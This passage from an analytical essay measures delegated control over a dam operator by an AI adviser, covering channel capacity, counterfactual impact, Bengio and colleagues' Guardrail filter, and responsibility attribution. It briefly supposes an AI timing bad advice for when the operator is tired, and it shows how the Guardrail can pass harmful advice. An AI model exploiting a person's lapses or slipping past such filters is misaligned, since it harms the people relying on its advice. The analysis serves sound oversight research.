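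*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), an introduction to a related measure, avoids this mistake by relying on interventions instead of observed patterns. The dam's past records, for example, are a poor guide to what opening the gate would do. At the dam, somebody could toss a coin each night to decide what the AI advises, whatever the gauge reads. An operator who relies on the gauge would then act independently of the advice, while one who follows 90% of the advice would match it on 90% of nights.

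The trial with physicians in Pakistan came close to this, because the researchers randomly chose who would receive flawed recommendations. At a real dam, randomizing the advice would mean sometimes giving the operator advice that could flood the valley. Researchers could test her in simulated storms instead, but she may be more willing to follow the advice, or to experiment, when no one can drown.

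### The most an answer could carry

Intervention alone doesn't determine how often the AI should give each kind of advice in the test, and the table shows that this matters. One solution is to use whichever frequencies let the advice carry the most information to the gate. The result is the channel capacity,

C = max [H(Z) − H(Z|Y)],

where the maximum is over all the ways of choosing how often to give each answer, and the answers are set by intervention. Engineers use the same quantity to work out how much information a noisy telephone line can carry.

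For the operator who follows 90% of either kind of advice, the capacity is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, reached by giving each kind half of the time. The capacity is the same in the rainy season because it depends only on how she would respond to each answer.

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) used channel capacity to measure how much control an agent has over its surroundings, and named this measure empowerment. It measures what an agent could do, whether or not the agent does it. Salge and colleagues compare it to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even with no bottle to open. Researchers developed the idea partly to explain how an animal or robot might behave sensibly without a specific goal, by preferring situations that keep its options open.

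When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-two logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can produce. The original measure counts only effects the agent can perceive. For delegated control, it makes more sense to count effects on the gate even if the AI never learns about them.

Channel capacity gives sensible results for several operators:

| Operator | Bits from the advice to the gate |
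|---|---|
| Has already decided to open the gate | 0 |
| Obeys "open" but overrules "keep it shut" | 0 |
| Follows 90% of either kind of advice | 0.53 |
| Always obeys | 1 |

Capacity also distinguishes approval from veto. Suppose the operator is too busy to respond on two nights out of ten and decides for herself on the others, opening the gate on half of those nights. The capacity is zero if the AI needs her approval to act and 0.03 bits if it can act unless she objects.

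The measure doesn't support the usual ranking of queries. An operator who obeys every recommendation gives the AI one bit of influence over the gate, and so does an operator who follows a strict rule based on the AI's report of the water level or its forecast of flood risk. The lookup, the prediction and the recommendation score the same because each answer completely determines a choice between two actions.

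An operator who did the opposite of the advice on 90% of nights would also have a capacity of 0.53 bits. This is reasonable if the AI knows about her habit, because it can get the gate opened by advising her to keep it shut. If it doesn't know, its advice still affects the gate, but it can't use that advice to get the outcome it wants.

### From the gate to the flood

The people in the valley care about floods, and the AI's advice carries much less information about floods than about the gate. Suppose again that the operator follows 90% of the advice and the AI says "open" and "keep it shut" equally often. The flood risk is 7.5% after "open" and 27.5% after "keep it shut". The advice then carries 0.53 bits about what she does, but only about 0.05 bits about whether a flood occurs. Even if she always obeyed, it would carry only about 0.09 bits about whether a flood occurs.

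The number is small because most of the uncertainty about a flood comes from the storm. Somebody who knows only the advice still can't confidently predict whether the valley will flood. But bad advice makes a flood nearly four times as likely as good advice does, so 0.05 bits can matter a lot.

Channel capacity can also differ when the advice has the same effect on the valley. One operator follows each kind of advice 75% of the time. Another always obeys "open" but obeys "keep it shut" half of the time. For both, changing the advice changes the flood risk by 12.5 percentage points. The capacity of the channel from the advice to the gate is 0.19 bits for the first operator and 0.32 bits for the second, because if the second operator leaves the gate shut, the advice must have been "keep it shut". That certainty is useful for sending a message, but it doesn't increase the advice's effect on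 flood risk.

Whether a policy ranks above a plan can depend on which outcome is measured. Consider the night when the best rule is to open the gate if the gauge reads high and shut it if the gauge reads low. If the outcome is the gate's position, the AI's choice carries one bit whether it fixes the position in advance or waits for the reading, because an obedient operator carries out one choice between two positions in both cases. If the outcome is a flood, the policy ranks higher, because the choice of policy can change the average risk by 22 percentage points and the choice of plan by only 12. If the AI picks each of the two plans half of the time, its choice carries about 0.02 bits of information about whether a flood occurs. If it does the same with the best and worst policies, its choice carries about 0.08 bits.

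Researchers who calculate empowerment must make the same choice. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select which parts of the future to count. If the sensor chosen for the dam includes a logbook into which the operator copies every forecast, a probability with two decimals can again carry 6.7 bits, even if she never acts on it.

### Whose behaviour the calculation describes

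Calculating the capacity requires knowing how the operator would respond to each possible answer, including answers the AI has never given. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of an agent's actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. The operator can similarly be wrong about how she responds to advice. If she thinks she follows either kind of advice 60% of the time but actually follows it 90% of the time, she will calculate a capacity of 0.03 bits when the true capacity is 0.53 bits.

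Her behaviour may also vary in ways the AI can detect. Suppose she is tired on half of nights and obeys without question, while on the other half she ignores the advice and decides at random whether to open the gate. If the calculation pools all nights, her action matches the advice 75% of the time and the capacity is 0.19 bits. If it treats the two kinds of night separately, the average capacity is 0.5 bits. The higher figure is more relevant for an AI that can recognise when she is tired, because it could save its bad advice for those nights.

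People also learn, whereas Douer and Meyer's formula assumes that the person and the machine behave consistently over time. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it settles, but it may never settle if the AI's developer keeps replacing the model. Channel capacity has the same problem, because an operator who has just seen the AI make a serious mistake may follow much less of its advice the next night.

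### Influence over things that don't matter

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies how much power people keep when an AI acts alongside them, and shows that capacity can be a bad measure of that power. In one example, a person has three moves and might want any of four goals, and a robot decides what those moves can affect.

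If the robot activates a board with seven switches, the person can flip one switch or none on each of three moves. Eight options per move give nine bits of empowerment, but the switches don't affect any of the goals. If the robot instead lets the person pursue the goals, the person can attain any of the four with certainty. This gives only 3.7 bits, because there are just 13 distinguishable courses of events: the person reaches one of four goals on one of three moves, or reaches none. A robot designed to maximise the person's empowerment would therefore activate the board.

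Measuring how much the outcome reveals about a person's goal doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose somebody is equally likely to have either of two goals and succeeds 90% of the time, and failure looks the same for both. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal from the outcome. If somebody then rewires the system so that pursuing either goal produces the other, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never succeeds.

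Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each, in which neither problem could occur. In only 57.8% of these environments was the situation with the highest empowerment also the one where events revealed most about the person's goal. They prove that capacity is an upper limit on how much events can reveal about the goal. Capacity also limits how reliably a person can attain many different goals, since reliable success would reveal which goal the person was pursuing. A person therefore can't have much power when capacity is low, but may have none even when it is high.

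For the dam operator, the measure leaves out who chooses the goal of the advice. Suppose two operators each follow 90% of their AI's advice. One has told her AI how much the stored water is worth, while the other has let her AI decide. The capacity is 0.53 bits for both, although only the second operator has also delegated the choice of goal.

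## Measuring delegation by counterfactual impact

After a flood, people want to know what difference the AI's answer made. Channel capacity doesn't measure this, because it covers every answer the AI might have given. Counterfactual impact measures it as the outcome with the actual answer minus the outcome in a baseline chosen for comparison, usually one in which the AI gives no answer.

Suppose the dam operator who follows 90% of her AI's advice would open the gate with a probability of 0.8 without any input from it.

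| What the AI answers | Chance that she opens the gate | Flood risk | Impact compared with silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open" | 90% | 7.5% | −2.5 points |
| Nothing | 80% | 10% | 0 |
| "Keep it shut" | 10% | 27.5% | +17.5 points |

The answer "open" has little impact because she would probably have opened the gate anyway, but the choice between the two answers could change the risk by 20 points. Impact measures only the effect of the answer the AI gave, whereas delegated control also depends on the answer it could have given. If the AI gives good advice every night, she will see only a series of 2.5-point improvements and may conclude that she hardly depends on it.

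### A filter that compares each answer with silence

Bengio and colleagues use a measure of this kind in the Guardrail, their filter for answers that raise the risk of a specified harm too much compared with silence. The Predictor estimates both risks, and the Guardrail compares them as log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The system withholds the answer if

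ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)] ≥ α,

where p₁ is the chance of harm after the answer, p₀ is the chance after silence, and α is a threshold that the designers choose.

If the harm is a flood, its log-odds are −2.20 after silence, −0.97 after "keep it shut" and −2.51 after "open". Compared with silence, the two answers change the log-odds by about +1.23 and −0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would release "open" and withhold "keep it shut". Withholding "keep it shut" would reduce the operator's risk of a flood from 27.5% to 10%.

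The threshold protects against a single answer that makes the harm much more likely than giving no answer would. It applies to true answers too, such as accurate instructions for sabotaging the gate. Because the threshold is measured in log-odds, it is sensitive to rare disasters. Raising a risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 adds 2.30 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. A threshold of 0.5 would block an answer that caused the first increase and allow one that caused the second, even though the second adds ten percentage points.

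The comparison fails when silence is dangerous, as it was for the gate program. If the operator always leaves the gate shut when she hears nothing, the difference for "keep it shut" is −0.12, because she ignores the advice one night in ten. The Guardrail would release that advice, although "open" would have made the risk 20 points lower. For the same reason, an AI that says nothing about a danger has no impact by this measure, however much a warning would have helped.

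The Guardrail also depends on the Predictor's estimates. If the Predictor wrongly puts the risk after "keep it shut" at 11%, the difference is only 0.11 and the bad advice passes. Designers can set a low threshold to allow for such errors, but that would also block more of the useful answers.

### Which baseline to use

The same answer can look harmful or helpful depending on the baseline.

| Baseline | Flood risk in the baseline | Impact of "open" | Impact of "keep it shut" |
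|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10% | −2.5 points | +17.5 points |
| Another adviser, who says "open" | 7.5% | 0 | +20 points |
| Her old habit of leaving the gate shut | 30% | −22.5 points | −2.5 points |

The two impacts differ by 20 points in every row. Subtracting one answer's impact from the other's cancels out the baseline, so calculating delegated control doesn't require choosing a baseline.

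Silence is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the AI was never deployed or that it is present but does nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an early definition of inaction used the first meaning and later definitions use the second. The difference matters if the operator has come to rely on the AI for warnings, because under the second meaning, the more she relies on it, the less harmful its bad advice seems. When the AI says nothing, she may assume that all is well and open the gate with a probability of only 0.2, which makes the risk 25%. The advice "keep it shut" then adds just 2.5 points.

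Lindner and colleagues were reviewing attempts to train AI agents to avoid side effects. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward, proportional to how far the world has moved from a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three baselines:

- The starting state, which gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that it didn't cause. If engineers lowered the reservoir for repairs, such an agent might fill it again.
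- The world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. An agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt might then put it back after collecting the reward, because the vase would have fallen if the agent had done nothing.
- The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This removes the reason to put the vase back.

Lindner and colleagues describe a fault in the last baseline too. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. They also note that inaction is unsafe for tasks that need continuous control, such as operating a dam gate in a storm or driving on a highway, where a car will probably crash if its driver does nothing. They regard designing a safe baseline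 for such tasks as an open problem.

Defining harm also requires choosing a baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) requires the question to specify a default action and offers no general method for choosing it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a default level of well-being, arguing that it isn't enough to compare an outcome with what would otherwise have happened. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that outsiders can roughly estimate from an AI's behaviour how much harm the AI expects a decision to cause, but they too must specify a baseline decision.

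### When several causes would each have been enough

Impact can also be zero for every cause of an outcome. Suppose the operator asks two AIs whether to open the gate, planning to open it if either says yes, and both say yes. She would still have opened it with only one yes, so neither answer had any impact, although together they cut the flood risk from 30% to 5%.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure for such cases. A cause's degree of responsibility is

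1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. For each of the two AIs, only the other's answer would have to change, so N is 1 and the degree is 1/2. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6. At 1,001 to 0, the degree is 1/501.

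According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure matches how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively. The exact numbers have less support. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2ᴺ sometimes fits intuition better. With that formula, each voter in the 11–0 election would have a degree of responsibility of 1/32 instead of 1/6.

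Douer and Meyer doubt that the measure is much use for working out how much a person contributes in an intelligent system. The measure is deterministic and applies to a known outcome, while a designer needs to know the average contribution over future events. They add that people and machines usually do interdependent work, so neither simply substitutes for the other.

The dam example shows why determinism matters. Suppose an operator always obeys the AI, it tells her to keep the gate shut, and the valley floods. Suppose also that any storm that would cause a flood with the gate open would cause one with it shut. In 100 storms with the gate shut, about 30 will cause floods, and five of those would have happened anyway. The AI's degree of responsibility is therefore 1 for each of the 25 floods that opening the gate would have prevented, and 0 for each of the other five. Nobody will know which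 kind of flood this was unless somebody can reconstruct the storm.

Chockler and Halpern's separate definition of blame partly answers this objection. Blame is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting, given what they knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows who. That marksman's responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. If the AI knew the dam's flood risks, its blame for advising the operator to keep the gate shut would be 0.25, because a quarter of storms would cause a flood that depended on the advice. This equals the 25-point difference between the two answers, so the averaged measure agrees with delegated control when the operator is obedient.

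### Dividing blame between people and AI

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) use a baseline in which people make every decision. They treat bringing in an AI as blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely than in that baseline, and as less blameworthy if the AI saves money or effort. To assign responsibility for a single mistake, they consider whether a person deciding alone would also have made it, and whether the AI had asked a person to review the case.

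They tested this on 5,863 chest X-rays, which a system had to sort into pneumonia and normal. A weak image-recognition model decided the cases it was confident about and passed the others for review to a stronger model, which stood in for a doctor. The results are therefore weak evidence of how real doctors would have done.

| Type of mistake | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer would have avoided it | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |
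| The reviewer would have made it too, and the AI didn't ask | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for asking |
| The reviewer would have made it too, and the AI asked | 2 | The reviewer |

In the 83 cases, the diagnosis would have been the same if the AI had asked for a review. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin still hold the AI and the designer responsible, because a responsible AI ought to consider whether human help might reduce the chance of a mistake. That is a reasonable rule, but it means that they assign more than half of the 156 mistakes attributed to the AI and the designer on the basis of what the AI should have done rather than the difference it made.

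Their other case shows how a baseline can include a judgement about who is right. They replaced one of two human essay graders with GPT-4 and scored the new grades by how closely they agreed with the original human ones. Agreement was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they put the blameworthiness at 0.522. This method counts every disagreement against the AI, even if GPT-4 gave the fairer grade.

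Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, compare what happened with the lowest risk the participants could have achieved together. They divide the difference using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could be added. In their example, two cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. If both had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, so the risk of a crash would have been 0.12. The first car's share of the 0.88 difference is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first was better able to stop.

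The same method applies to the operator who follows 90% of the advice. If the AI advises her to keep the gate shut, the flood risk is 27.5%, compared with a lowest possible risk of 5%. The AI's share of the 22.5-point difference is 10 points and the operator's is 12.5, because she could have opened the gate whatever the AI said. This assumes she could have known that the advice was bad, which may be unfair if she asked because she didn't know. If the AI says nothing, its share is 1.25 points, because it could have advised her to open the gate. Its impact would be zero if measured against silence.

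People's judgements of blame don't closely match counterfactual impact. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American participants stories about a person and an AI who steal from bank accounts. In one version, the person orders the AI to hack the accounts and it obeys. Participants thought the theft would have been about as unlikely without the person as without the AI, but on a scale from 0 to 100 they rated the person's blame at 87 and the AI's at 47. When the AI gave the order and the person carried it out, they still blamed the person more, at 87 compared with 57 for the AI.

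An AI that only gives advice may therefore get less blame than its influence justifies. The stories describe deliberate crimes, though, and people may be more lenient toward an operator who followed bad advice in good faith. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that tracing an AI's contribution can't settle who is accountable. It also cites evidence that an AI may have little influence on a project's overall direction but shape many small decisions that its users don't notice.

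### Many people asking one model

One operator's answer can have a modest impact even if the model that produced it affects thousands of people. Suppose 1,000 operators on separate rivers each ask an AI what to do on the same stormy night, and all follow its advice. They should open their gates, but each AI wrongly advises keeping the gate shut 1% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, about ten dams get bad advice on a typical night, which causes 2.5 extra floods on average. If all the operators use one model with a flaw that makes every answer wrong on the same nights, there are no extra floods on 99 nights out of 100 and 250 on the other. The average impact of an answer is the same in both cases, but 250 floods at once would overwhelm any rescue service.

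Bengio and colleagues imagine that the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and that severe harm to 100 users would require it to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If 1% of possible Predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure depends heavily on independence, because a single misunderstanding of how people become vulnerable could produce many of the mistakes together and make the true share far larger. They present the example only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

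Answers that are good individually can also cause harm together. Suppose 100 dams stand on tributaries above a city, which floods if more than 60 of them open their gates on the same night. Opening a gate lowers the risk in the valley just below it, so the model advises every operator to open, and the city floods. No single answer had any impact on the city, because the other 99 dams would have flooded it anyway. Each answer's degree of responsibility is 1/40, since 39 other dams would have to stay shut before changing that answer could prevent the flood. But if the model had advised every operator to keep the gates shut, the city would have stayed dry.

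Delegated control has the same problem as impact here. If we hold the other 99 answers fixed, no operator has delegated any control over the city to the AI. We find control only when we change all the model's answers together, as a flaw or an update would.

*Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games* (2020) offers a measure that would capture the single operator. The paper separates responsibility for what has happened from responsibility for what could still happen. In a majority vote, one of its forward-looking measures gives even the smallest group of voters the maximum score of 1, because the others might split evenly and leave the decision to that group. This measure may be too sensitive, since one voter in a million gets the same score as one in a committee of three.

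A Guardrail set to prevent a flood in the city might also give odd results. If it evaluates each answer separately, it may release all 100. If it takes into account the answers already given to other operators, it will release 60 and withhold the rest, so the operators who ask late get no advice, even if their valleys are in the most danger. Bengio and colleagues' measure for a whole deployment suits this case better. It compares the risk when the system answers all questions through the Guardrail with the risk when it answers none.

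### A cracked dam

An AI can have more impact by answering one lookup than by running the gate for years. Suppose the operator asks for the latest sensor readings from the dam wall, and the AI reports a widening crack. She lowers the reservoir and calls in engineers, which cuts the chance that the dam fails from 50% to 1%. If a failure would do 1,000 units of damage, the answer prevents an expected 0.49 × 1,000 = 490 units of damage.

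At another dam, an AI runs the gate through 100 storms over ten years. The average flood risk is 4% per storm, compared with 5% if the operator had run the gate herself. If a flood does 100 units of damage, the AI prevents 100 storms × 0.01 × 100 units = 100 units of expected damage, about a fifth as much as the lookup.

The policy still delegates more control. If the worst policy would have made the average risk 26%, the choice of policy could change the expected damage by 100 × 0.22 × 100 = 2,200 units. For the lookup, the choice between reporting the crack and reporting a sound wall changes the expected damage by 490 units.

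The lookup's large impact also comes from an unusual night. If sensors find such a crack on one night in 1,000, and a report of a sound wall changes nothing, the average lookup prevents 0.49 units of damage. The policy prevents one unit per storm, so it has the higher expected impact per use before anyone knows about the crack.

Counterfactual impact also depends on the baseline. If an engineer had been due to inspect the wall the next morning, the chance of failure without the AI's report might have been only 2% instead of 50%. The report would then have prevented 10 units of damage, even though the crack, the report and the operator's response were all the same.

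The comparison of delegated control assumes that a terrible policy would stay in place for ten years. An operator would probably notice sooner, because a 26% risk means about one flood in every four storms. If she took back control of the gate after ten storms, the choice of policy could change the expected damage by only 220 units, less than half as much as the lookup could. She would have no such chance to correct a false report that the wall was sound, because she might learn of the mistake only when the dam failed.
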